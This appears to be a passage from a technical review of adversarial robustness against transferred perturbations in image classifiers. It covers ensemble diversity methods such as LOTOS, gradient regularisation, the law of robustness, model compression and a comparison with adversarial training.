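An attacker who can choose the surrogate could cancel the whole benefit of the cap. The most damaging surrogate left the uncapped target with 13.1% robust accuracy and the capped target with 12.9%. By contrast, the regularised support vector machines of Demontis and colleagues stayed safer than the weakly regularised ones whichever of the two surrogates the attacker used.

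Capped surrogates also worked better against uncapped targets, so similarity between the two models can't be the only reason for their success. A cap may also shrink the part of the surrogate's gradient that the target doesn't share, as regularisation seems to do in small models. Measuring gradient alignment between the same networks would test this.

The perturbation budget in these transfer tests was probably larger than in the thesis's white-box tests. Perturbations transferred between capped networks left the target with 13.9% robust accuracy here, while a direct attack in the thesis left 41.4%. At a smaller budget, the capped target might keep some of its advantage against capped surrogates.

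The higher transfer rate weakens ensembles, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny later found a use for it in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. The thesis's method finds an adversarial example close to each image to be forgotten, then trains the model further on those examples with their wrong labels. In the thesis's analysis, this works better when the same examples would also fool a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten images. Capping the layer norms makes this more likely.

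### Making the layers respond to different directions

LOTOS (layer-wise orthogonalization for training robust ensembles) keeps the cap on layer norms but adds a training penalty to make the networks in an ensemble differ. The penalty discourages corresponding layers in different networks from responding strongly to the same direction. The direction that a layer stretches most is called its top singular vector.

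Take a layer $A$ in one network and the corresponding layer $B$ in another, with top singular vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$. At each training step, the algorithm feeds $v_B$ into $A$ and $v_A$ into $B$, leaving out the biases, and measures the length of each output. Any length beyond an allowed maximum $m$ adds to the loss:

$$\max(\lVert A v_B \rVert_2 - m,\,0) + \max(\lVert B v_A \rVert_2 - m,\,0)$$

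The algorithm sums this over all pairs of networks and all chosen layers, multiplies it by a weight, and adds it to the ordinary classification loss. FastClip already tracks the top singular vectors, so the penalty adds little computation. Training three ResNet-18 networks took 33 seconds per epoch without a cap, 75 with the cap and 79 with LOTOS.

Suppose, for example, that both layers stretch one direction by 1 and the perpendicular direction by 0.4. If their top directions coincide, each layer turns the other's top vector into an output of length 1. With $m = 0.8$, the value Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose for most of their tests, the penalty is 0.4. Turning one layer's top direction by about 41 degrees brings both outputs down to 0.8 and the penalty to zero, so the top directions don't have to become perpendicular.

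LOTOS cut the transfer rate by about 20% across the settings tested. Stricter settings reduced transfer more but made the individual networks less robust and less accurate. When random vectors replaced the top singular vectors, transfer fell only slightly below that of ordinary networks with capped layer norms, so the choice of vectors matters.

The penalty covers only one direction per layer, although a layer may stretch many others nearly as much. They argue that one is enough for convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across the image. In a simplified layer of this kind, the singular vectors are waves of different frequencies, and a small filter responds similarly to neighbouring frequencies. Suppressing the response to one wave should therefore suppress its neighbours too. Their theorem says that if $A$'s response to $B$'s top direction is at most $\epsilon$, its response to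 $B$'s $p$-th direction is at most

$$\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + \pi \lVert f \rVert_2^2\, T^2\, \frac{p}{n}}$$

where $f$ is a filter with $T$ entries and $n$ is the number of input values.

This guarantee is useful for only a few directions on images the size of CIFAR-10's. For a 3 by 3 filter with a norm of 1 and a 32 by 32 input, the limit exceeds 1 from the fifth direction onwards, even if $\epsilon$ is zero. A layer with a cap of 1 can't respond that strongly anyway, so the limit adds nothing beyond the cap. Halving the filter's norm would extend the useful range to 16 directions, so small weights help. The proof also assumes that $B$'s top directions are neighbouring frequencies, which need not be true.

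The experiments support the shortcut better than the theorem does. Penalising 15 directions instead of one lowered the transfer rate by less than a percentage point, and penalising 20 or more made training worse. Penalising only the first layer worked about as well as penalising every convolutional layer. LOTOS can therefore combine different architectures, since the first layer of each receives the same image.

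### Where the six percentage points come from

The main result of the LOTOS study is a gain of six percentage points in robust accuracy for ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10. The published version, *Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity* (Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025), repeats the figure. The gain is relative to ensembles with uncapped layer norms, and most of it comes from the cap.

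The next table gives robust accuracy in percent against separately trained surrogates, averaged over those with and without the cap. DLA (deep layer aggregation) is a more complex image network, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of ten.

| Ensemble | Uncapped | Capped at 1 | Capped, with LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30.3 | 35.2 | 36.3 |
| Three DLA, CIFAR-10 | 26.7 | 32.8 | 34.5 |
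| Three ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 15.2 | 18.9 | 20.2 |
| Three DLA, CIFAR-100 | 16.5 | 19.4 | 21.0 |
| Three ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 16.4 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| Nine ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 45.1 |

In the first row, the cap adds 4.9 points. The LOTOS penalty adds 1.1, which is about as much as results vary between runs. Clean accuracy barely changes, from 95.3% without a cap to 94.6% with LOTOS. The cap therefore helped the ensemble, at least on this average over surrogates, despite the higher transfer rate between capped networks.

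The penalty matters much more without batch normalisation, where it adds 5.8 points for an ensemble of three networks and 17.6 for nine. Without the penalty, tripling the ensemble adds only about one point. Averaging more networks gives little protection if they all tend to fail on the same perturbed images.

### The size and direction of the gradient

LOTOS changes the layers but does not control their combined effect on the input gradient. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (Adam, Smirnov and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study, controlled the gradients directly. It trained LeNets, small convolutional networks, on MNIST digits. Separate experiments controlled the length and the direction of the gradient of the true class's probability with respect to the input.

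The first experiment was meant to explain why perturbations often transfer better in one direction than in the other. The two networks in each pair started with the same weights, but after training one had a gradient of length 0.1 and the other had a longer one. The table shows the percentage of perturbations that transferred in each direction.

| Length of the longer gradient | Made on the short-gradient network | Made on the long-gradient network |
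|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82 | 82 |
| 1 | 83 | 56 |
| 3 | 78 | 28 |
| 5 | 76 | 18 |
| 7 | 77 | 14 |

The direction of the effect fits the linear formula for transfer. Alignment is the same whichever network is the target, so any difference in the damage must come from the length of the target's gradient, and the network with the shorter gradient resists better. But the effect is smaller than the formula predicts. A 70-fold difference in gradient length should produce a 70-fold difference in damage, yet the transfer rates differ only by a factor of about five. The attack's L-infinity budget of 1.0 was so large that the gradient at the original image was a poor predictor of the loss at the perturbed one.

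A small gradient also didn't make a network robust. When the attack used the small-gradient network's own gradients, it still fooled that network 98% of the time. Adam and colleagues warn that a small gradient can create a false sense of security against simple attacks.

In the second experiment, they trained pairs of networks together, alternating between an update that improved classification and one that moved the cosine between the two gradients towards a chosen value. They kept the gradient lengths similar so that only the direction would differ. The next table shows results averaged over 20 pairs per setting, first for an iterative gradient-sign attack and then for a high-confidence version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

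| Goal for the two gradients | Gradient-sign attack, transfer each way | Carlini–Wagner attack, transfer each way |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% and 31% | 4% and 5% |
| Parallel | 72% and 74% | 70% and 69% |
| Perpendicular | 12% and 13% | 2% and 2% |
| Opposite | 44% and 49% | 46% and 49% |

The gradients of ordinary pairs had an average cosine of 0.21, and the penalty lowered it to 0.002 in the perpendicular pairs. This cut transfer by about half, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.9%. Under the linear formula, perpendicular gradients should stop transfer completely, so the remaining transfer must depend on how the gradients change as the input moves.

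The result for opposite gradients contradicts the formula. A perturbation that harms one network should help the other, but transfer was much higher than between ordinary pairs. Adam and colleagues suggest that the perturbation first raises the second network's confidence, then moves the image past the point where confidence peaks, so confidence falls again. They also note that training never made the gradients exactly opposite, as their average cosine was about −0.9.

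Adam and colleagues estimate that an attacker who moves along the average of two perpendicular gradients needs a perturbation twice as large to harm both networks as to harm one. But they don't account for the average being shorter than either gradient. The perturbation needs to be only 41% larger to do the same first-order damage to both networks.

### Adding smoothness

Because controlling gradient direction addresses only part of the problem, Yang and colleagues trained the ensembles in *TRS* with two additional loss terms, one to make the members' gradients less similar and the other to make each member smoother. They derived both terms from their bounds on transfer.

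They tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with eight white-box attacks, and it outperformed six other ways of training ensembles. When they separated the two terms in an ablation, each contributed to the ensemble's robustness. This agrees with the 2019 result, in which perpendicular gradients removed only about half of the transfer.

The smoothness term and a cap on layer norms constrain a model in different ways. A linear classifier with very large weights is smooth because its gradient is constant, but a tiny perturbation can still fool it. One study's finding that smoother models share fewer adversarial examples is therefore compatible with the other's finding that capped models share more.

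A separate test gave less consistent results against outside surrogates. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained TRS ensembles of three networks with the default settings. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 ensemble had a robust accuracy of 30.8%, compared with 30.3% for an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-100, it had 12.3%, below the ordinary ensemble's 15.2%. With DLA networks, TRS raised robust accuracy by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. Tuning the method for each network might have improved the weaker results.

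Adding the cap and the LOTOS penalty to TRS raised the ResNet-18 ensemble's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30.8% to 41.5%, with each contributing about half of the gain. Clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, the same combination raised robust accuracy by 8.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by six points.

### From ensemble members to an outside surrogate

Transfer between ensemble members is a reasonable measure of the threat from an attacker who copies the defender's training method. In the LOTOS experiments, adversarial examples transferred well between capped networks, and outside surrogates with a similar cap were also the most damaging to capped targets. Transfer between ensemble members is misleading about the threat from an attacker with an ordinary surrogate, because the capped target did best against that attacker.

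Penalties that make an ensemble's members differ from each other are harder to extend to networks outside the ensemble. The defender can calculate the angle between two of their own networks and train it towards 90 degrees, but this training does not include the attacker's surrogate. To first order, a perturbation from outside the ensemble changes its average score by the average of the perturbation's effects on the members. Making the members perpendicular to each other lowers this average only if it also increases their angle to the surrogate.

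If the members of an ensemble have perpendicular gradients, the squared cosines between a surrogate's gradient and theirs can't add up to more than 1. A surrogate could therefore have a cosine of 0.25 with every member of an ensemble of up to 16, and 0.25 is about what Zimmer and Karame measured between ordinary networks. Making a handful of members perpendicular does not by itself guarantee any protection from such a surrogate.

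Tests with separately trained surrogates are therefore more informative than transfer rates within the ensemble. In these tests, LOTOS had a robust accuracy 5 to 7 points higher than the ensemble with only capped norms, for every surrogate tried. Its worst result was 18.5%, compared with about 13% for each of the other two ensembles.

The attacks in that test used one surrogate at a time, always of the same architecture as the target. A more determined attacker could train a whole LOTOS ensemble and compute one perturbation against all its members, as Zimmer and Karame's attacker combined ten surrogates. Such a perturbation would have to work in many directions at once, so it might undo much of the penalty's benefit.

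The defender of a single model can't use the disagreement between members. Adam and colleagues don't claim to defend a single model, but they note that their method can also train a new network against an existing one. A defender could use this to make a target's gradient less aligned with that of a popular public model. The attacker could then switch to a surrogate that the defender had not included.

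## Does a model's size change how well it resists transferred perturbations?

Larger networks are often harder to fool than small ones, especially after adversarial training, but a high parameter count alone does not make a network robust. Most experiments on size used white-box attacks, so their results may not apply to transferred perturbations. The evidence is clearer for compressed networks. A moderately pruned or quantised copy usually fails on the same perturbations as the original, because the two networks have almost the same gradients.

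### More parameters with the same norm

Parameter count and weight norm can change independently. For example, a ReLU neuron with no bias, one incoming weight of 2 and one outgoing weight of 2 contributes 8 to the sum of squared weights. Two copies of this neuron, with every weight reduced to √2, together compute the same function and also contribute 8. Doing this to every neuron in a hidden layer doubles the number of parameters without changing the norm or the response to any perturbation.

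A small network can have very large weights, so a network's size doesn't determine its weight norm. In their digit experiments, Demontis and colleagues changed only the norm and kept the parameter count fixed. We therefore can't use their results to predict what happens when a defender adds layers.

Extra parameters could still help indirectly, because they let training choose from more functions, and some of these may be smoother.

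### The law of robustness

As a rule of thumb, fitting $n$ training examples takes about $n$ parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. If a function $f$ with $p$ parameters fits noisy data closely enough, then

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

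where $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm. The symbol $\gtrsim$ hides constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the function fits the noise.

The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels. For a network with 470,400 parameters, $nd/p$ is 100, so the Lipschitz constant must be at least about 10. Quadrupling the parameters halves this minimum to 5, and lowering it to 1 takes about 47 million parameters. The theorem assumes that the data are scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. At that scale, a function with a constant of 10 can change from one label to the other over a distance of 0.2.

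The proof starts with a single function whose Lipschitz constant is $L$. It assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function gives nearly the same output for almost all of them:

$$\Pr\bigl(\lvert f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f]\rvert \ge t\bigr) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{dt^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

Here $c$ is a constant that depends on the data. With 784 dimensions, $c = 1$ and $L = 1$, at most 4% of inputs have an output that differs from the average by 0.1 or more. The probability that such a function fits all $n$ random labels of $+1$ and $-1$ is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. Since $p$ parameters give roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Solving for $L$ gives the law that $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

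### What the law assumes

The first of the law's three main conditions is that the function must vary smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters can't be astronomically large. Bubeck and Sellke show that without this condition, networks with three or more layers could violate the law, so even a result about parameter count needs some limit on the size of the weights.

The second condition is isoperimetry. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy it, and the law also allows mixtures of such distributions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that isoperimetry gives a stronger guarantee than Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities, when $L$ is below $\sqrt{d/c}$, which is 28 in the MNIST example if $c$ is 1. Without isoperimetry, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a minimum $L$ of order $\sqrt{n/p}$,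 regardless of the number of dimensions. For the MNIST network, this minimum is about 0.36 instead of 10, which is too low to rule out a smooth fit.

Third, the labels must contain noise that cannot be predicted from the input, and the model must have memorised some of it, so that its training error is below the noise level. The law does not cover a network whose training stops before this point, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped robustness.

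Under the law, large networks can be smooth but need not be. The law sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke show that some functions come close to that minimum. One such function places a smooth bump at each training point, with its height set by the label. It needs $n(d+1)$ parameters, or 47.1 million for MNIST. There is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to find this function. For example, the two-layer networks that Vardi and colleagues studied gained almost no robustness from extra width.

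The law also leaves out the surrogate, so even a network with a high Lipschitz constant may resist transferred perturbations.

### Does robustness grow with size in practice?

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier MNIST experiments in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which trained networks of several sizes on perturbed images. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

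The pixels in an image are not independent, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced the pixel count of 784 with an effective dimension of between 15 and 150. Under their law, a robust model then needs roughly 1 to 10 million parameters, compared with 60,000 under the rule of one parameter per example. They call the comparison with experiments "highly speculative". The experiments measured accuracy on new images under L-infinity attacks, while the theorem concerns training error and the L2 norm. The prediction also varies tenfold with the choice of effective dimension.

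By the same reasoning, a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, but the networks being trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that there may have been no robust ImageNet models simply because the networks were too small.

Mądry and colleagues give a more intuitive reason why size should matter. A fairly simple boundary can separate the clean images, but one that also keeps every permitted perturbation of each image on the correct side has to bend around many more points, and a small network may be unable to represent it. This argument applies to adversarial training. Ordinary training gives a network no signal to use its extra parameters this way.

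They also found that as capacity grew, transferred perturbations became less effective and the gradients of the source and target networks became less correlated. This fits the linear formula for transfer. Their best CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against the strongest white-box attack and more than 64% accurate against transferred perturbations. For MNIST, the figures were 89% and more than 95%.

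*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested the effect of depth on ImageNet by adding two blocks of layers to Inception v3. The attack used a single gradient step with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Network | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Inception v3 | 78.4 | 27.2 |
| Standard | Deeper version | 78.7 | 30.0 |
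| Adversarial | Inception v3 | 77.6 | 74.5 |
| Adversarial | Deeper version | 78.1 | 75.6 |

The extra depth added 2.8 points under standard training and 1.1 under adversarial training, while adversarial training added more than 45. That larger gain did not hold under one attack with many small steps, where the adversarially trained Inception v3 was only 3.0% accurate at the same budget. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust than smaller ones of the same architecture, but the gain from depth in this comparison is small.

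They also found that reducing weight decay in the adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. Zimmer and Karame found that reducing weight decay made ordinary networks more robust to transferred perturbations. The results are compatible because the first concerns adversarially trained networks and one-step attacks, while the second concerns a target that differs from its surrogates.

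Widening a network can make its predictions less stable under attack. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, separated clean accuracy from perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted label an attack doesn't change. Among networks trained with the same penalty on unstable predictions, the wider ones had better clean accuracy but worse stability. Robust accuracy depends on both, so it could go up or down. They recommend strengthening the penalty as the network gets wider. A defender who copies the settings of a small network may therefore get too little protection in a large one.

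### Large targets and small surrogates

More recent experiments confirm that size alone does not stop transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) computed perturbations on small ImageNet networks, such as MobileNetV2 and a tiny vision transformer, and applied them to larger networks from several families. The L-infinity budget was 16/255, twice the usual size. When both the small and large networks had standard training, the large ones correctly classified only 33% of the perturbed images on average.

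An attacker can therefore fool a large network without training one as large. But the experiment can't show whether a smaller target would have done better or worse, because all the targets were larger models and differed in architecture. A cleaner test would be to train one architecture at several widths, apply the same perturbations to every version and compare networks with similar clean accuracy.

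Results for text classifiers are mixed. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) compared several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Before the models were adapted to a new task, attacks succeeded less often on larger BERT and RoBERTa models but more often on larger GPT-2 models. Size made little difference, since all the average success rates were between 42% and 47%. "Transfer" in the title means adapting a trained model to a new task, so these figures do not measure how well perturbations from a surrogate model work.

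### Does a compressed copy fail on the same images?

Developers often compress a network so that it can run on a phone or a sensor. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole groups of weights, and quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits. Both usually start from the trained network, so the compressed network is a very different target from a small network trained from scratch.

A company might keep its full network private and sell devices that contain a compressed copy. An attacker who can read the copy could use it as a surrogate for the original. If the company has instead compressed a publicly available network, an attacker could use the public network as a surrogate for the compressed copy.

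Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, tested whether perturbations transfer between full and compressed networks in both directions, using a small network for MNIST digits and another, CifarNet, for CIFAR-10. They retrained each network after compressing it. With light pruning, perturbations transferred both ways. Perturbations computed on the full network did slightly less damage to a copy pruned to about the point where its clean accuracy began to fall.

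The paper's conclusion states that perturbations from very heavily pruned networks work well against the full network, but its results section reports that they were ineffective. The results section is more reliable because it describes the measured accuracies. This discrepancy matters little in practice, since these networks had also lost much of their clean accuracy.

Quantisation made almost no difference to transfer above 8 bits and weakened it only slightly at 4 bits. Zhao and colleagues suggest that transfer weakened at 4 bits because using so few bits cuts off the largest weights and activations. When many weights share the same maximum value, an attacker who reads the quantised copy cannot tell which of them mattered most in the original.

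In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) removed between 10% and 50% of the filters from four CIFAR-10 networks. They computed perturbations on each full network and applied them to its pruned copies. These are the accuracies for ResNet-50, in percent, when they removed the filters with the smallest L2 norms.

| Filters removed | Clean images | DeepFool | PGD |
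|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 37.1 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 80.6 | 39.7 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 79.0 | 39.7 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 82.0 | 40.4 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 74.9 | 35.9 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 70.4 | 33.8 | 8.3 |

PGD left so little accuracy that it could hide small differences between the copies, so DeepFool is more informative here. Accuracy under DeepFool was always about half of clean accuracy. Pruning therefore changed the network's clean accuracy but not the fraction of it that survived the attack.

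When Vora and colleagues used a different criterion to prune 10% of MobileNet's filters, accuracy under PGD rose from 7.4% to 18.3%, but it fell to 4.6% when they pruned 20%. If having fewer parameters protected the network, removing more of them would not normally eliminate the benefit, so the gain at 10% probably has another cause.

Some studies have found less transfer. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) tested universal perturbations, which are single patterns meant to fool a network on many images. These perturbations showed only limited transfer between pruned and full networks, and some conclusions about compression differed between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. A 2023 review, *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, also notes contradictory experimental results in this area.

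### Why compressed copies stay vulnerable

Gradient alignment explains much of the transfer between a network and its copy. In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) measured gradient alignment and transfer in networks that classify imagined movements from electrical recordings of the brain. They used data from nine people and three training runs per setting. The table shows their results for the EEGNet architecture. The last two columns compare how much accuracy the same network loses to a transferred perturbation and to a white-box attack.

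| Network | Clean accuracy | White-box accuracy | Alignment with full network | Transfer, full to copy | Transfer, copy to full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 57.4% | 22.8% | – | – | – |
| Half the weights removed | 58.4% | 23.6% | 0.92 | 96% | 93% |
| 8-bit copy | 57.4% | 22.6% | 0.998 | 99% | 99.7% |

For the pruned copy, the linear formula predicts that transferred perturbations do 92% of the white-box damage. The measured values, 96% and 93%, are close to this, although the formula describes a rise in loss rather than a drop in accuracy. In a second architecture, pruning lowered the alignment to 0.90, and transferred perturbations did about 90% of the white-box damage in both directions.

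By comparison, the alignment between Zimmer and Karame's separately trained image networks was about 0.25. A compressed copy inherits the original's weights, so it also has most of the part of the original's gradient that separately trained networks don't share. Each is therefore an unusually good surrogate for the other.

Pruning half the weights reduced transfer in all nine people's data, so the effect is probably real, but it is too small to be useful as a defence. Pruning 70% of the weights left accuracy at 26.0% before any attack, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among the four classes. The small drop to 24.0% under the white-box attack is therefore not evidence of robustness.

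Quantised networks can look safer than they are because rounding leaves attacks without a useful gradient to follow. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, found that 8-bit image networks remained vulnerable to perturbations computed on a surrogate with ordinary gradients.

Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, does not preserve the smoothness that the large network could have. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law applies to the small network's own parameter count, and that the large network's size lowers the minimum Lipschitz constant by at most a logarithmic factor. If a small network with 470,400 parameters still fits the noise in MNIST's labels, its Lipschitz constant must again be at least about 10, up to logarithmic factors, even if the large network had 47 million parameters.

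### Networks trained to be compressible

Compressing a trained network mostly leaves its weaknesses unchanged, but training a network to compress well can create new ones. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which a few neurons or a few singular values dominate each layer. Developers want this structure because they can delete the other neurons or singular values with little effect on performance. But it also makes the layer respond very strongly to a few directions, which an attacker can target.

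Their theorem separates the overall size of a layer's weights from the way the layer distributes that size. For a layer with $h$ inputs and outputs and $k$ equal nonzero singular values, it reduces to

$$\lVert W \rVert_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\,\lVert W \rVert_F$$

where $\lVert W \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose $h$ is 100 and the Frobenius norm is 10. If all 100 singular values are equal, each is 1, and so is the bound. If only 25 are nonzero, each is 2 and the bound is 4. The layer is then twice as sensitive in its strongest directions, for the same weight decay penalty.

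The bound becomes uninformative for very compressible layers. In this example, it is greater than 10 once fewer than ten singular values remain, but the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. A rising upper bound also doesn't prove that the norm itself rises, so Barsbey and colleagues add lower bounds with similar implications.

Their experiments support the mechanism more directly. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, kept the Frobenius norm of that layer fixed and penalised the sum of its singular values, which pushes the smaller ones towards zero. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations also aligned more closely with the layer's strongest directions and changed the hidden layer's output more, relative to its original size. Robustness fell similarly in ResNet-18 and vision transformers, and the effect persisted under adversarial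 training.

Penalising weight size can make a network easier to fool. Group lasso, a common penalty on the length of each neuron's weight vector, shrinks the weights, which makes the network more robust, but it also concentrates them in fewer neurons, which makes the network less robust. In these experiments, the harm from concentration eventually outweighed the benefit from shrinkage.

Barsbey and colleagues also found that raising the Frobenius norm, a measure of overall weight size, made networks more vulnerable to perturbations tailored to each image, but not to universal ones. Making networks more compressible increased their vulnerability to both kinds, because a dominant direction affects the network's response to almost every image.

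However, a universal perturbation does not necessarily transfer to other networks. Perturbations would transfer more easily between separately trained compressible networks only if the networks' dominant directions matched. The LOTOS ensembles give some reason to expect this, since penalising top directions shared between their members reduced transfer.

Networks built on the same pretrained layers are a more obvious concern. Barsbey and colleagues trained a compressible ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, then trained a new final layer for CIFAR-10 while keeping all the other layers frozen. The new classifier had the same weakness. If several products reuse the same public network like this, an attacker could look for its most sensitive directions once and try them on every product.

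Defenders can reduce the damage without giving up pruning. Barsbey and colleagues added a training penalty that kept the strongest filters in each layer at similar strengths, and chose how much to prune from each layer according to how much of its total strength would remain. Together these changes improved clean and robust accuracy after pruning. Without them, a network trained to be compressible kept its accuracy better than an ordinary one under heavy pruning, but it was not as robust at any level of pruning as the ordinary network had been before pruning.

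## How does controlling weights compare with other defences against transfer?

Adversarial training protects a single network against transferred perturbations much better than adjusting weight decay does, and it also protects against query attacks. When Zimmer and Karame compared defences, an adversarially trained network had 69% robust accuracy against transferred perturbations, compared with 51% for a network with specially tuned training settings. The strength of weight decay during adversarial training can still change robust accuracy by several percentage points, but the evidence for this comes mainly from direct attacks on the trained network rather than attacks transferred from a surrogate.

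### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it. For each batch of images, it attacks the current network with a few gradient steps, then updates the weights using the perturbed images. Seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes per batch, so training takes about eight times as much computation.

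Adversarial training aims to minimise the loss on the worst perturbation within a budget, so the defender doesn't need to know which surrogate the attacker uses. Controlling weights doesn't require this knowledge either. But a network can reduce its weight decay penalty just by shrinking its scores, whereas it must classify perturbed images correctly to reduce the adversarial loss much. Adversarial training still gives no guarantee, because the attack used in training may miss the worst perturbation and is run only on the training images.

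### When a network hides its gradients

To save time, some early versions of adversarial training computed each perturbation with a single gradient step. A network can defeat that attack without becoming robust if its loss curves near each training image so that the gradient points in a direction unhelpful to the attacker. Harmful perturbations still exist, but the attack no longer finds them. This effect, called gradient masking, is a likely reason why the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues trained withstood one large step but rarely withstood many small ones.

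Transferred perturbations get around gradient masking because the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial training on very small perturbations masked gradients, as Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy recount in *RobustBlack* (2024). Doubling the perturbation budget was enough for the 2017 black-box attack to succeed, but training on larger perturbations made the network more robust.

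Large weights can mask gradients too. Suppose a linear classifier has a weight norm of 2 and gives an image a score of 6, so the boundary is 3 units away. Multiplying its weights and bias by four raises the score to 24 but leaves the boundary where it was. 32-bit arithmetic now rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1, so the computed input gradient is zero and a gradient attack on this classifier can't move the image. An attacker who uses the original classifier as a surrogate gets a normal gradient, and a step slightly longer than 3 units makes both classifiers misclassify the image.

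Weight decay discourages this kind of growth. A network trained without it may therefore look more robust in a white-box test than one trained with it, only because the attack stalled.

A white-box attacker can do anything that a transfer attacker can, so a well-designed white-box attack should succeed on at least as many images. If transferred perturbations do more damage, the white-box attack is failing and the target's gradients may be masked. Zimmer and Karame's results for a small amount of weight decay don't fit this pattern. Those networks resisted transferred perturbations better, and masking the target's gradients would not stop a transfer attacker, who never uses them.

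### Borrowing perturbations from other models

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2018), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed that networks trained with one-step attacks stayed vulnerable to perturbations from undefended networks. To fix this, they added to the training data perturbations computed on several other, already trained networks. Because those networks stay fixed, the network in training can't weaken their perturbations by changing its own loss and has to learn to classify the perturbed images.

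Compared with ordinary one-step adversarial training, the method made networks more robust to perturbations transferred from surrogates that had played no part in training, but it slightly lowered clean accuracy. Attackers later reduced this robustness considerably with stronger transfer methods, such as averaging gradients over shifted copies of the image. The training perturbations represented these later attacks less well than earlier ones.

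*Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a narrower defence, aimed at attackers who download a public model instead of training their own surrogate, as many would. The defender trains against perturbations from a small, varied selection of public models. On ImageNet, the defended network was 62% accurate under the strongest transfer attack tested, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network. The defended network's clean accuracy was 78%, two points below that of an undefended network.

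This defence reduces clean accuracy only slightly because it does not try to protect against white-box attacks. It suits a company that can keep its weights secret and expects attackers to use public surrogates. That assumption does not cover an attacker who trains a private surrogate, perhaps by copying the defence.

### A direct comparison

Zimmer and Karame compared their tuned networks with adversarial training and with JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from an image before the network classifies it. They used the same attacks as in their other CIFAR-10 experiments. The table gives percentages for a single network. The second row averages the five lightest settings from their weight decay experiments, and the last column divides transfer robust accuracy by clean accuracy.

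| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer | Robust accuracy, queries | Transfer robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 95 | 0 | 26 to 34 | 0 |
| Almost no weight decay | 88 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| JPEG compression | 85 | 35 | 30 | 41 |
| Four tuned settings | 87 | 51 | 30 | 59 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 | 80 |

Adversarial training beat the tuned network by 18 points under transfer attack and by 38 under query attack, with clean accuracy only one point lower. The tuned network also had a different learning rate, momentum and batch size from the default, so weight decay alone does not explain its 51%. Reducing only the weight decay gave about a third of adversarial training's transfer robustness.

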